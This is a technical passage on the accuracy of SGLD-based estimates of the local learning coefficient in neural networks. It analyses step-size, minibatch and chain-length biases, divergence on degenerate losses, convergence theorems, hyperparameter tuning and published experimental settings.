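One possible reason, illustrated by the 2×2 network, is that the chain is too short for the weights to spread fully. With ε = 5 × 10⁻⁷, which Furman and Lau used for their smallest networks, and 50,000 steps, a weight that the loss exerts no force on drifts by about √(50,000ε) = 0.16. The penalty at γ = 1 would let it drift by about 1. If the chain starts at W₁ = identity and W₂ = 0, the limited drift hardly affects the estimate, which comes out near 2, because the four entries of W₂ have positive curvature and settle within a fraction of the run.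 If both matrices start at zero, there is no curvature in any direction, and the loss reaches its proper average only after the weights have spread far enough. The short chain can be treated, roughly, as if a penalty of 1/0.16², or about 40, held it in place. With nβ = 72,000, the exact average is then 1.35 instead of 1.5, or 10% too low.

Running the chain for much longer would correct this estimate, because the exact average at γ = 1 is 1.49, but it would make the other one worse. Given enough time, W₁ would drift from the identity to non-invertible matrices, where the more degenerate branch begins, and the estimate would fall from 2 to about 1.5. As in the two-parameter test with γ = 0.2, the good result depends on a chain that is too short to mix. Hitchcock and Hoogland consider it a central open problem to determine what region such chains effectively cover.

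### Half the codimension

All of these DLN tests are limited, whatever the starting point, because the local coefficient in a DLN is always exactly half the codimension of the zero-loss set, as Lehalleur and Rimányi observed. The codimension at a point is the number of parameters minus the dimension of the largest branch through that point. The 2×2 network, for example, has codimensions 3 and 4 and coefficients 1.5 and 2. In other models half the codimension is only an upper bound on the coefficient, and Hitchcock and Hoogland warn readers to allow for this before applying their results to other networks.

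The restriction is severe because it means that every degenerate point of a DLN has ordinary points next to it with the same coefficient, where the loss is quadratic in some directions and exactly flat in the rest. Someone who knew where to find such a point could get the exact coefficient without any sampling, by counting the positive curvatures there and halving the number. This method fails for the loss w₁²w₂⁴, since it gives 1/2 at points on the line w₁ = 0 away from the origin, while the coefficient at the origin is 1/4.

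The benchmark includes no losses that rise as the fourth or eighth power of the distance from a whole branch, for which even a moderate penalty can reduce the estimate to almost nothing. Only the two-parameter tests compare estimates for such losses with exact values. In those tests, the SGLD estimates averaged 0.14 where the true value is 1/4, and 0.11 where it is 1/6.

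## Why the sampler can be biased or diverge

An SGLD estimate can be wrong because the steps were too large, the minibatches too noisy or the chain too short, and the cause can't be identified from the estimate alone. On a quadratic loss, each of these errors has an exact formula, and they don't all have the same sign. On degenerate losses, the chain can also diverge within about six steps after appearing stable for thousands.

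### Step size and minibatch noise

Take one direction with curvature κ, put w* at zero, and write a = nβκ + γ, so that the slope of the log density at w is −aw. A minibatch gives this slope with a random error ξ, which has mean zero and variance s² after the multiplication by nβ. One SGLD update is then

w ← (1 − εa/2)w + (ε/2)ξ + η

where η is the injected noise. If the errors at different steps are independent, each step adds ε²s²/4 to the variance on top of the ε from η. Solving for the stationary variance v as before gives

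v = (1 + εs²/4) / (a(1 − εa/4)).

An exact sampler would have v = 1/a. The direction contributes nβκv/2 to the estimate, so its contribution is larger than under exact sampling by the factor (1 + εs²/4)/(1 − εa/4). Finite steps reduce the denominator and gradient noise increases the numerator, so both bias the estimate upward.

The formula breaks down at εa = 4, where the factor 1 − εa/2 equals −1. Each step then moves w to the opposite side of the minimum at the same distance, and the noise accumulates without limit. Above 4, the oscillations grow geometrically. All directions share one ε, so the steepest direction sets the limit for the whole network. With nβ = 72,000 and a largest curvature of 10, ε has to stay below 5.6 × 10⁻⁶. A stable chain can still be badly biased. At εa = 2, half the limit, the steepest direction contributes twice what it should, and keeping its error under 10% requires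 εa below 0.36.

How large is s²? If the model can reproduce the true distribution, the gradient of a single sample's loss at w* has variance κ, because both quantities equal the Fisher information. Averaging over b samples and multiplying by nβ gives

s² = (nβ)²κ/b.

The minibatch noise term, εs²/4, is nβ/b times as large as the step-size term, εnβκ/4, where b is the batch size, κ is the curvature and ε is the step size. With nβ = 72,000 and b = 500, the ratio is 144. For κ = 1 and ε = 10⁻⁶, the finite step size raises the variance by under 2%, but minibatch noise multiplies it by 3.6, so a direction that should contribute 0.5 to the estimate contributes 1.8. Limiting the increase from minibatch noise to 10% would require a step size of about 4 × 10⁻⁸.

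With noiseless labels, as in the tests by Furman and Lau, the minibatch error vanishes at w* but not elsewhere, since the curvature differs from batch to batch. Consider linear regression with one output, noiseless labels and d independent standard normal inputs. Averaging the squared distance from w* over random batches shows that the chain is stable only if

εa(1 + (d + 1)/b) < 4.

With 1,000 inputs and batches of 500, the limit on εa falls from 4 to 1.33. Looking at gradients at w* would not reveal the problem.

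For non-quadratic losses, *Stochastic Gradient Leimkuhler–Matthews Integrator with Second Order Discretization Error* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives the part of the bias proportional to ε. The expression adds the Hessian of the negative log density to the covariance of the gradient noise, and weights the sum by a function that depends on the quantity being averaged. For the average of w² on a quadratic loss, it gives (ε/4)(1 + s²/a), which agrees with the formula for v to first order. A larger batch shrinks the covariance but does not change the Hessian term.

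Running longer doesn't remove this bias either. In the bounds that Ye and colleagues compile for SGLD, the mean squared error of an average over k steps of size ε is at most a constant times 1/(kε) + ε². The first term is random fluctuation and the second is squared bias. For a given k, the bound is smallest when ε is proportional to k^(−1/3), so halving the root-mean-square error takes eight times as many steps, each half as large. With independent, unbiased draws, four times as many would be enough.

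### Chains that are too short

A chain that starts at w* takes time to spread. By the burn-in formula given earlier, the loss in one direction completes 63% of its eventual rise after about 1/(εa) steps and 95% after three times as many. Until then, that direction contributes too little, so this error biases the estimate downward, while the other two errors bias it upward.

The stability limit makes slow relaxation hard to avoid. Since ε can't exceed 4/a in the steepest direction, the relaxation time in the shallowest direction, in steps, is at least a quarter of the ratio of the largest a to the smallest. For example, if the curvatures range from 10 to 10⁻⁴, with nβ = 72,000 and γ = 1, then a ranges from 720,000 to about 8, and the shallowest direction has a relaxation time of at least 22,000 steps. Keeping the steepest direction accurate to 10% raises this to about 240,000 steps.

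Exactly flat directions relax even more slowly, in 1/(εγ) steps, but on a quadratic loss this does no harm because they contribute nothing anyway.

Two samplers can agree even when both give estimates that are too low. Furman and Lau compared SGLD with MALA, starting both chains at the same parameter and using the same step size. Their agreement is evidence against a large bias from finite steps or minibatches in that small network. But the estimates would also have agreed if both chains had been too short, because both would have been low by similar amounts.

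### Errors that cancel

Since the errors have opposite signs, they can offset each other. Suppose a loss has two curved directions, with κ = 1 and κ = 0.001, so that λ = 1. The sampler uses full gradients and no penalty, with nβ = 10,000, and each estimate averages 200 draws after burn-in. The table gives the expected contributions, which the average over many independent chains would approach.

| ε | Burn-in steps | Steep direction | Shallow direction | Estimate |
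|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 1,000 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 1.00 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1,000 | 0.571 | 0.211 | 0.78 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 | 0.667 | 0.500 | 1.17 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 | 0.513 | 0.500 | 1.01 |

The estimate in the first row is correct to two decimals because two errors cancel. The steep direction has εa = 1, which inflates its contribution by a third, from 0.5 to 0.667, while the shallow direction has had time to reach only two-thirds of its full value. Halving the step size alone changes the estimate to 0.78, and making the burn-in ten times as long alone changes it to 1.17. Only reducing the step size and lengthening the burn-in together, at a hundred times the computation, makes both contributions and their total accurate.

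In tests against known coefficients, a mean error close to zero at one particular step size may come from the two errors cancelling. Hitchcock and Hoogland compared generic and special parameters at whichever step size had the best average accuracy. Such a search would find a cancellation if there were one, but we can't tell from their averages whether it did. Settings that are accurate because of cancellation would work badly on a network with a different mix of curvatures, since the balance between the two errors depends on that mix.

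### Runaway chains

The loss w⁴ has no curvature at its minimum, so the formulas for the quadratic no longer apply, and the chain takes much longer to spread out. Near zero the gradient is too small to counteract the noise, so the chain diffuses freely until w² is about 1/√(nβ), which takes around 1/(ε√(nβ)) steps. With nβ = 72,000 and ε = 10⁻⁷, that is 37,000 steps, compared with 140 for a quadratic direction with κ = 1. For w⁸ it is about 610,000.

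The second consequence is worse. Leaving out the penalty, the update for w⁴ is

w ← w(1 − 2εnβw²) + η.

When |w| is below R = 1/√(εnβ), the drift moves the chain closer to zero. Beyond R, the drift overshoots zero and the chain lands farther away on the other side, where the slope is steeper and the next overshoot is larger. Even without noise, a chain at 1.1R moves to −1.56R, then 6.1R, −439R and 1.7 × 10⁸R. Two steps later the value is too large for single-precision arithmetic, and the program returns NaN ("not a number"). The penalty's pull grows only in proportion to w, so it can't stop this.

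A smaller step size moves R outward, but for any fixed ε the Gaussian noise will eventually carry the chain past it. How soon this happens depends very strongly on ε. With nβ = 72,000 and ε = 10⁻³, a single noise draw of 3.7 standard deviations takes the chain from zero past R, and a draw that large occurs about once in 5,000 steps. At ε = 10⁻⁴ the draw would have to be 37 standard deviations, which is too rare to occur in any practical run.

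Langevin sampling approximates a diffusion, a continuous-time process with exactly the right long-run distribution. Roberts and Tweedie (1996), in *Exponential convergence of Langevin distributions and their discrete approximations*, showed that the finite-step approximation may not converge even when the diffusion does. Adding an accept-or-reject rule, as MALA does, prevents this divergence, but the corrected chain may still fail to converge exponentially fast. On w⁴, for instance, nearly every proposal from a point far beyond R lands at a much higher loss, so the rule rejects it and the chain stays where it is.

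Mattingly, Stuart and Higham (2002) showed in *Ergodicity For SDEs and Approximations* why a diffusion can converge while its finite-step approximation diverges. Their convergence proof for the diffusion requires that the process can lose its dependence on its starting point inside some bounded region, and that it moves inwards on average outside that region. They express the second condition with a function V that grows to infinity with distance. The expected value of V after a step must be at most αV plus a constant, for some α below 1. Taking finite steps preserves the first condition, and also preserves the second if the drift is globally Lipschitz, meaning that a move of length r changes the drift by at most a fixed multiple of r. For steeper drifts the second condition fails in general, and they constructed examples in which the chain escapes to infinity at every step size. For a loss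 proportional to w⁴, they proved that with positive probability the distance from zero is always at least as large as a sequence that doubles at every step.

That result concerns chains that run forever. Hutzenthaler, Jentzen and Kloeden (2009), in *Strong and weak divergence in finite time of Euler's method*, studied what happens when a fixed stretch of time is divided into more and smaller steps. Almost every path converges to the path of the diffusion, but the expected distance between the two goes to infinity. This happens because a few paths escape and their values grow doubly exponentially, which outweighs the low probability of escape even when that probability is exponentially small in the number of steps. Every moment of the chain's position also goes to infinity. On w⁴ the expected loss is a fourth moment, so the expected value of λ̂ over all runs goes to infinity as the steps shrink,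 even though nearly every run gets more accurate.

So the expected value is the wrong standard for judging the sampler here, because users care about the probability that a run of a given length stays close to the diffusion. The theorem is also narrower than Hitchcock and Hoogland's statement that the method diverges whenever the gradient grows faster than linearly. It covers one-dimensional equations whose drift or noise grows at least as fast as |x|^p for some p > 1, which excludes a drift of x log|x| even though that grows faster than linearly.

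Hutzenthaler and colleagues simulated an equation with a cubic drift and a known solution, in which the noise grows with the position, unlike SGLD's. They split the time from 0 to 3 into 1,000 steps and averaged the squared position over 100,000 runs, repeating this ten times for each noise level. At the lowest level, 2, the averages were between 0.45 and 0.47, close to the exact 0.474. At level 6, five of the ten averages were NaN. The other five looked plausible, at 0.51 to 0.55, but were only about a third of the exact 1.54. At level 7, all ten were NaN.

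In a network, the chain can reach an unstable place without any unusual noise, by drifting along a flat direction. Take the loss u²v² and start at u = v = 0, where all curvatures are zero. As u drifts away, the curvature in v rises to 2u², and the stability limit becomes

εnβu² < 2.

With nβ = 72,000 and ε = 10⁻⁵, the chain is safe while |u| is below 1.67. An exact sampler at γ = 1 would spend about 1% of its time beyond that. There, the SGLD chain begins to overshoot in v, and a large v pushes u back towards zero. The loss may spike briefly, or the chain may diverge. A short chain almost never gets that far, because u drifts by only about 0.2 in 5,000 steps. Running a longer chain to reduce the shortfall from slow relaxation can therefore cause divergence at a step size that had seemed safe.

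### What the convergence theorems assume

Theorems that guarantee SGLD's convergence to the full posterior rule out runaway chains by assumption. Hitchcock and Hoogland sort the assumptions into two main kinds. Raginsky and colleagues (2017), like many others who study SGLD as an optimization method, assume that the gradient of the log density is globally Lipschitz. Teh and colleagues (2016) assume instead that some function V ≥ 1 with bounded second derivatives satisfies

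‖∇V(w)‖² + ‖∇log π(w)‖² ≤ C V(w)

at every w, where π is the target density and C a constant. A function with bounded second derivatives grows at most like the square of the distance. The inequality therefore allows the gradient of log π to grow at most in proportion to the distance, which is also the fastest growth a Lipschitz gradient can have. A more general framework that Chen and colleagues published in 2015 implies the same inequality when one applies it to SGLD.

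Deep linear networks with more than one layer violate both assumptions. Hitchcock and Hoogland prove this by counting degrees. Each entry of the product W_N ⋯ W₁ is a sum of terms that each multiply N weights, one from every layer. The network's output is therefore a polynomial of degree N in the weights, and the squared error has degree 2N unless all its highest-degree terms cancel. The coefficients of those terms are averages of products of two inputs, so the terms cancel only if the inputs satisfy a particular polynomial equation. This has probability zero if the inputs come from a distribution with a density.

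Scaling the weights also shows this growth. If the network's output on some training input is nonzero, multiplying all the weights by t makes the outputs grow as t^N, the loss as t^(2N) and its gradient as t^(2N−1). The gradient grows linearly in t only when N = 1, the one case where the minimum is not degenerate. With two layers, it already grows as t³. The penalty adds only a term proportional to t to the gradient, which is negligible for large t.

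The same scaling argument applies to ReLU networks without biases, because multiplying every weight in an N-layer network by t > 0 multiplies its outputs by t^N. Under squared error, the gradient then grows faster than any Lipschitz bound allows if the network has two or more layers. Under cross-entropy, the loss on a misclassified example grows as t^N, so the gradient exceeds the bound if there are three or more layers.

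The recent work of Ye and colleagues on the exact bias doesn't fill the gap, because it requires the penalised loss to be strongly convex outside some ball, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction by at least a fixed amount. The loss u²v² with the penalty added doesn't meet this condition. At the point u = v = r, the curvature of u²v² across the diagonal is −2r², and nβ times that outweighs any fixed penalty strength γ once r is large enough.

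Hitchcock and Hoogland attribute the fast growth to the degenerate minima. The two occur together in deep linear networks, but they are separate properties. For example, the loss w⁴/(1 + w²) behaves like w⁴ near zero, with coefficient 1/4, but it behaves like w² far from zero and its gradient is globally Lipschitz. The theorems fail because of the loss far from w*, in regions that an estimate of the local coefficient does not need to sample. Their failure is therefore weak evidence against local estimates, but it also means they cannot explain why those estimates succeed when they do.

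### Why local estimates can work anyway

No theorem applies to the runs in which SGLD estimated the coefficients of deep linear networks roughly correctly. A possible explanation is that a short chain covers only a limited region in practice, called its effective support. Every polynomial has a Lipschitz gradient on a bounded region, so Hitchcock and Hoogland think convergence could be proved for bounded parameter spaces. But they point out that such a theorem would not explain their results, because their experiments do not confine the chain to a bounded set.

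In k steps, a free weight can spread to only about √(εk). As in the 2×2 network, this limit acts roughly like an extra penalty of 1/(εk). For the digit classifier with 1.86 million weights, 400 steps at ε = 10⁻⁵ amount to an extra penalty of 250, compared with the γ = 100 that Lau, Murfet and Wei set, so the short chain does more than γ to keep the samples local.

However, the region has a large radius. A typical weight of the classifier moves by at most about 0.06 in those 400 steps, but if most directions are nearly flat, the moves of all 1.86 million weights combine to a distance of about 86 from w*. The chain stays local in the sense that each weight changes little, but it travels far in a random direction, so a proof that relies on a small radius would not apply to it.

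The product εk also shows when a short chain gives the right answer. Suppose that the loss near w* is quadratic in some directions, with curvatures of at least κ, and exactly flat in the others, and that a more degenerate point lies at distance r along one of the flat directions. The curved directions have settled when εk is well above 1/(nβκ), and the chain has not yet reached the other point while εk is well below r². So a good estimate requires

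1/(nβκ) ≪ εk ≪ r².

With nβ = 72,000, κ = 0.01 and r = 0.5, the two ends are 0.0014 and 0.25. The longest acceptable chain is therefore just under 180 times as long as the shortest, and a user could choose a length in that range without knowing the range exists. The loss has roughly this form at the generic parameters of a deep linear network, and SGLD was accurate there.

The range is narrower at the special, most degenerate parameters. For example, if a network has a single weight in each of its N layers and a target of zero, its loss is proportional to (w₁w₂⋯w_N)². Starting from zero, the weights all have to spread until nβ(εk)^N is about 1, so the lower end of the range is (nβ)^(−1/N), which is 0.004 for two layers and 0.33 for ten. If the local description of the loss holds only up to distances of about 1, a chain on the ten-layer network has almost no room between too short and too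 long. The numbers differ for real layers, which have many weights, but the narrow range may partly explain why SGLD's estimates at special parameters were too low.

To turn this sketch into a proof, a local theorem would need to show that a chain started at w* stays, with high probability for k steps, in a region where the step size is stable. It would also need to show that, within those k steps, the average loss settles to its value under the posterior restricted to that region. With λ = 100 and nβ = 72,000, estimating the coefficient to within 5% requires that average to be accurate to within 0.00007. Existing theory supplies the remaining step, from the restricted average to λ(w*), at least for small neighbourhoods.

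Standard proofs that a chain stays near a minimum rely on a surrounding barrier of higher loss. The time to cross the barrier grows exponentially with nβ, so the chain has ample time to settle before it escapes. A degenerate minimum may have no barrier along its flat directions, in which case the chain diffuses away after about r²/ε steps, however large nβ is. A theorem for this case could hold only for a limited range of chain lengths and would have to specify the upper limit.

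Existing local results address other questions. Zhang and colleagues (2017) studied how SGLD reaches and escapes local minima when used for optimization. *Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics in the Lazy Training Regime* (2025) proves a bound in continuous time for networks whose weights barely move during training. The expected gap between the current loss and its minimum shrinks exponentially until the tangent kernel, a matrix built from the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, first becomes degenerate. The paper also shows that, with high probability, this never happens. The bound is useful for training because it shows the loss falling toward its minimum, but the estimator needs a proof that a chain starting at the minimum rises to an average excess loss of λ/(nβ) and stays there.

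## Choosing step size, localization strength and inverse temperature

The settings nβ and γ define the average that the SGLD estimator approximates, so changing them changes the answer even for a perfect sampler. The step size ε, batch size, chain length and number of chains should affect only how closely a run approaches that average. It therefore makes sense to choose nβ and γ first, then adjust the other settings until the estimate stops depending on them. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) applied the estimator to single attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information between positions in a text. They found that tuning mattered for the results, whereas the settings of their estimator for the trace of the Hessian affected little besides the noise.

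### Inverse temperature

Once a chain has settled, its loss exceeds the baseline loss by about λ̂/(nβ). For λ̂ = 100, the difference is 0.0014 at nβ = 72,000 and 3.3 at nβ = 30. Comparing this difference with the baseline loss is a quick check on nβ.

If nβ is too low, the loss rises until the network can no longer do its task, and the estimate describes a region far from w*. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) studied networks that memorise their training data long before they generalise. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, they warn that a low nβ lets the chain cross into other basins.

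If nβ is too high, the rise in loss is hard to distinguish from minibatch noise. With batches of 500 and a loss that has a standard deviation of 1 across samples, estimating λ = 100 with a standard error of 5 takes about 410,000 independent readings at nβ = 72,000, but only one at nβ = 30. A high nβ also lowers the largest stable ε. These problems help explain why language-model researchers use values of nβ far below n/log n.

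Cullen and colleagues suggest estimating at several values of nβ, fitting a straight line to λ̂ against 1/log(nβ), and taking the intercept. This works if the error comes from the multiplicity. For the loss u²v², the exact averages at nβ = 1,000 and 72,000 are 0.387 and 0.424, and the line through them has intercept 0.48, close to the true 0.5. But the localization penalty also makes the estimate rise with nβ. A single direction with curvature 0.01 and γ = 1 gives 0.25 at nβ = 100 and 0.45 at nβ = 1,000. The line through these has intercept 0.86, although λ is again 0.5.

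Another sweep multiplies nβ and γ by the same factor and divides ε by it. On a quadratic loss with full gradients, this does not change the expected estimate. If the estimate changes by more than its statistical error, either the loss is not quadratic over the region the chain covers or minibatch noise is distorting the result.

### Localization strength

The ratio γ/(nβ) is the curvature at which a direction contributes half of its full value, so the choice of γ determines which curvatures count toward the estimate. If γ is too high, the loss levels off almost immediately, just above the baseline, and the estimate is low. If γ is too low, the loss may keep rising as the weights drift, or it may fall below the baseline and make the estimate negative.

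Doubling γ shows how much the penalty matters. On a quadratic loss, doubling γ multiplies the exact average by a factor between ½ and 1. A factor near 1 means that nearly all the directions that contribute lie well above the threshold. A factor near ½ means that they all lie well below it, where

λ̂ ≈ nβ Tr(H)/(2γ)

and Tr(H), the trace of the Hessian, is the sum of the curvatures. On w⁴, doubling a strong penalty divides the estimate by four.

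Lau and colleagues point out that their estimator resembles older flatness measures from PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds the error of randomised predictors. Such a measure is the average rise in loss when Gaussian noise of variance σ² is added to the weights. This rise is about ½σ²Tr(H), which with σ² = 1/γ is the strong-penalty estimate divided by nβ. Lau and colleagues question the use of a Gaussian because the posterior of a singular model is not Gaussian. A large γ makes the sampled posterior Gaussian, so the estimator becomes the kind of measure it was meant to improve on.

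Lau and colleagues recommend a γ between 1 and 10 for chains that diverge or fall to lower loss. Cullen and colleagues would rather raise nβ than add any penalty, because the penalty changes the target distribution. However, raising nβ does not stop the chain from drifting along directions where the loss is exactly flat.

### Step size

Lau and colleagues consider the step size ε the setting that matters most for accuracy. If ε is too small, the chain does not settle and the estimate is too low. Cullen and colleagues note that in the extreme case the chain barely moves and the estimate is close to zero. If ε is too large, the estimate is too high or the chain diverges.

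A sweep over ε with a fixed number of steps can be misleading. For example, a quadratic loss with 300 directions, 100 each with curvature 1, 0.1 and 0.01, has λ = d/2 = 150. With nβ = 10,000 and γ = 10, the exact average is 144.9. The table gives the expected SGLD estimates with full gradients. The short run discards 2,000 steps and uses the next 500, while the long run continues until every direction has settled.

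| ε | Steps until the slowest directions reach 95% | Short run | Long run | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10⁻⁴ | – | diverges | diverges | – |
| 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 90 | 300 | 300 | 0.52 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 270 | 163 | 163 | 0.63 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1,400 | 148 | 148 | 0.92 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 27,000 | 104 | 145 | 1.00 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 270,000 | 56 | 145 | 1.00 |

As ε falls, the estimates from the long runs level off at 145. The short runs have no plateau at the small step sizes, and their estimate collapses if ε keeps falling without a longer chain. At ε = 10⁻⁷ the short run looks settled because its loss rises by only 0.0005 over the 500 recorded steps, which minibatch noise would hide. The number of steps should therefore grow by the same factor by which ε is reduced.

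The last column is a diagnostic that Lau and colleagues strongly recommend. It borrows MALA's accept-or-reject rule but uses it only to detect errors. For a step from w to w′, one computes

min(1, π(w′) q(w | w′) / (π(w) q(w′ | w)))

where π is the penalized posterior density and q(w′ | w) is the probability density of the step, proportional to exp(−‖w′ − w − (ε/2)∇log π(w)‖²/(2ε)). The average over steps should lie between 0.9 and 0.95, and computing it on one step in twenty is enough.

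A low average means large numerical errors, so ε should be lowered when the average is below this range and raised when it is above. Their appendix gives the opposite advice. Its formula for q also needs correcting, because it has drift ε and noise variance 2ε, which makes its ε half the ε of the SGLD update.

In the example, the recommended range corresponds to an ε of about 2 × 10⁻⁵ and an error of 2%. But the diagnostic's scale is misleading, because the average acceptance value can't fall below 0.5 on a quadratic loss. A settled chain without the rejection step is equally likely to make any move and its reverse, so at least half of the moves have an acceptance value of 1. A reading of 0.52 accompanies an estimate that is twice the correct value. Values near 1.00 are not evidence that the chain is long enough. If the program computes the acceptance rule on a single minibatch, it also misses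 the differences between minibatches, which can cause far more error than the step size does.

The acceptance range becomes stricter as a network grows. With one curved direction, an average acceptance probability of 0.9 corresponds roughly to εa = 1, where a = nβκ + γ, and that direction's contribution is a third too high. With a million equally steep directions, the same average corresponds to εa of about 0.01, and the error is 0.25%. The estimate for a large network may therefore still be good if the acceptance probability falls slightly outside the range.

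Lau and colleagues stress that users must tune separately for each model size, because larger networks tend to need smaller steps. They suggest that µ-parameterization, a way of scaling networks so that training settings carry over from small models to large ones, might make separate tuning unnecessary. Even within one size class of deep linear networks, average acceptance varied widely at the same ε, with a tail of low values that suggests unstable chains. The preconditioned samplers in the next section tolerate a wider range of step sizes.

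### Batch size, chain length and number of chains

Small batches raise the plateau of the loss and can destabilise the chain. The only drawback of large batches is the extra computation. The effect of batch size is much weaker at low nβ. For a model that can reproduce the true distribution, with nβ = 30, ε = 0.001 and b = 100, minibatch noise inflates the contribution of a direction with curvature 1 by only about 0.2%. Doubling b at fixed ε tests for this inflation directly. If the estimate clearly drops, noise was inflating it.

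The chain is too short if the loss is still rising when recording begins. Multiplying the smoothed loss by nβ before plotting it puts a slow rise on the same scale as the estimate. Too many steps waste time, and they can also reduce accuracy if the chain can drift along a flat direction to a more degenerate point or to lower loss. Lau and colleagues write that extra steps do not reduce accuracy, but this is true only for a chain confined to one neighbourhood, and their own remedies for negative estimates include a shorter chain.

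Cullen and colleagues give 200 to 1,000 draws and 100 to 500 burn-in steps as typical values, but stress that the effective number of independent draws matters more than the raw count. They prefer reporting that number to thinning the draws, for example by keeping only every tenth one, because thinning loses information.

They recommend four to eight chains. If one chain gives a much higher estimate than the others, its loss trace usually has a spike. Leaving out chains that diverged is risky because the remaining chains may have nearly diverged too. It is better to reduce ε for all chains.

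### Warning signs

| Sign | Likely causes | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| NaN values | ε above the stability limit, at w* or at a point the chain drifted to | Reduce ε and lengthen the chain by the same factor |
| Spikes in the loss | Chain close to the stability limit | The same; removing the spikes leaves the bias |
| Loss still rising | Chain too short, or γ too weak | Double the length, then repeat with a larger γ |
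| Negative estimate | Error in the baseline, w* not a minimum, or lower loss nearby | Recompute the baseline on all the data, then inspect the trace |
| Estimate above d/2 | ε too large, batches too small, or loss not quadratic | Halve ε, then double b |
| Chains disagree | Too few draws, instability, or chains in different regions | Compare the traces before averaging |

No single change fixes every negative estimate. Lau and colleagues list a smaller ε, a shorter chain and a larger γ as possible remedies. The first two may leave the region near w* underexplored, and a large γ can outweigh the gradient of the loss. If training stopped while the loss was still falling, w* is not a minimum, so the sampler's drift continues the training whatever settings are chosen.

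The local learning coefficient never exceeds d/2, so an estimate above d/2 must be wrong. Usually numerical errors have inflated it, as in the row with 300 in the table above. Even an exact average can exceed d/2 if the loss rises more slowly than quadratically. For the loss |w|, which has a kink at its minimum, nβ times the average excess loss is 1, while d/2 is ½. In a large network, the bound is too loose to reveal most errors. Lau and colleagues' estimates for the digit classifier were around 1,000, while d/2 is about 930,000.

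### What published settings measure

Researchers have used very different settings. Lau and colleagues alone used three combinations, one each for deep linear networks, the ResNet18 image classifier and a two-layer transformer. The most extreme settings are from *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (Billa, 2026), which tracked several geometric measures while small transformers learned tasks such as sorting and modular arithmetic.

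| Experiment | nβ | γ | ε | Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep linear networks, around 100 million weights (Lau and colleagues) | 72,000 | 1 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 steps, last 5,000 used |
| ResNet18 (Lau and colleagues) | 4,600 | 1 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 3,000 steps, last 300 used |
| Two-layer transformer (Lau and colleagues) | 22 | 100 | 0.001 | 20 chains of 200 draws |
| Attention heads (Wang and colleagues) | 30 | 200 | 0.001 | 4 chains of 200 draws, no burn-in |
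| Networks for modular addition (Cullen and colleagues) | 30 | 5 | 10⁻⁴ | 3 chains of 600 draws after 100 steps |
| Small transformers (Billa) | n, not stated | 10,000 | 10⁻⁵ | 500 steps, last 400 used |

The value for ResNet18 assumes β = 1/log n, where n is the number of CIFAR-10 training images, 50,000. Lau and colleagues give β = 1/log 100 for the two-layer transformer, and the table assumes that n is the batch size, 100.

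We can use two formulas from earlier sections to work out how much curvature these runs can detect. The threshold γ/(nβ) applies if the chain has settled, which takes about 1/(εγ) steps in a direction with little curvature. If the chain is shorter than that, its length sets the limit instead. The last column accounts for both effects and gives the curvature at which a direction contributes half of its full value in the actual run, assuming a quadratic loss and no step-size or minibatch errors.

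| Experiment | γ/(nβ) | 1/(εγ), in steps | Curvature that counts half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep linear networks | 0.000014 | 50 million | 0.010 |
| ResNet18 | 0.0002 | 5 million | 0.26 |
| Two-layer transformer | 4.6 | 10 | 4.8 |
| Attention heads | 6.7 | 5 | 6.8 |
| Networks for modular addition | 0.17 | 2,000 | 0.72 |
| Small transformers | 10,000/n | 10 | 10,000/n |

For the deep linear networks and ResNet18, setting γ to zero would give nearly the same estimates, because the chains end long before the penalty has much effect. The estimates are roughly half the number of directions with curvature above 0.01 for the deep linear networks and above 0.26 for ResNet18. The product of ε and the number of steps sets these thresholds.

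The runs on the two-layer transformer and the attention heads, by contrast, settle within a few steps, so Wang and colleagues' omission of burn-in introduces an error of less than 3%. But with their settings, a direction contributes half its full value only when its curvature reaches about 6.7, and a direction with much lower curvature contributes 0.075 times its curvature. Unless a head has many directions with curvature above 6.7, its estimate is closer to a multiple of the Hessian trace than to a count of directions.

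Cullen and colleagues' runs fall in between. Their training set has about 1,120 examples, so nβ = 30 is roughly a fifth of n/log n. A direction with curvature 1 would contribute 0.43 in a settled chain, but contributes 0.30 here because the 100-step burn-in is too short. Cullen and colleagues rightly interpret their absolute values only up to a scale that depends on the estimator.

Billa reports β = 1 but no n, and a training program that generates fresh examples throughout has no obvious dataset size. The curvature measurements in the same paper limit the possible values of n. For modular arithmetic, the largest curvature varied between 200 and 1,600 in the first 2,000 training steps. If ε has the same meaning there as here, a chain would be stable at a curvature of 1,600 only if nβ were below about 240, which would put the threshold above 40. Nearly every direction would then have curvature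 below the threshold, and the estimate would be close to nβ Tr(H)/(2γ).

### Sensitivity and repeatability

Cullen and colleagues estimated the coefficient of one trained model many times, varying only γ and the sampler's step size. The estimates differed by orders of magnitude, and at each step size tested, the relationship between γ and the estimate was log-linear.

The soft count of curved directions explains how the estimate depends on γ more directly than the proposed explanation, which is that the volume of parameters within the sampler's reach grows as the penalty weakens. The estimator averages the loss and does not measure that volume. Suppose the network has N directions in every tenfold range of curvature. Each tenfold increase in γ then moves N directions below the threshold and lowers the estimate by N/2, so the estimate falls in a straight line against log γ. If the penalty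 dominates everywhere, the estimate is proportional to 1/γ, which is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. In both cases, the slope reflects how the curvatures are distributed, and no single γ stands out as the right one.

As a different check, Billa ran the estimator five times at each of three checkpoints of the smallest model, which has 405,000 weights. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was below 0.05. The settings make this agreement easy to achieve. At γ = 10,000, each weight varies by only about 0.01, the loss becomes nearly uncorrelated with its earlier values within about ten steps, and each reading combines the effects of many weights. Five runs should therefore agree closely on the average effect of adding that much noise to the weights.

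This average may not be near the local learning coefficient, because all five runs share the same γ, nβ and ε and therefore the same bias. A chain with a step size so small that it never left w* would give even more repeatable estimates, all close to zero. Billa says the settings follow the recommendations of Lau and colleagues. However, Lau and colleagues advise a γ between 1 and 10 for difficult cases, and the largest value in their experiments is 100.

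### Keeping the settings fixed

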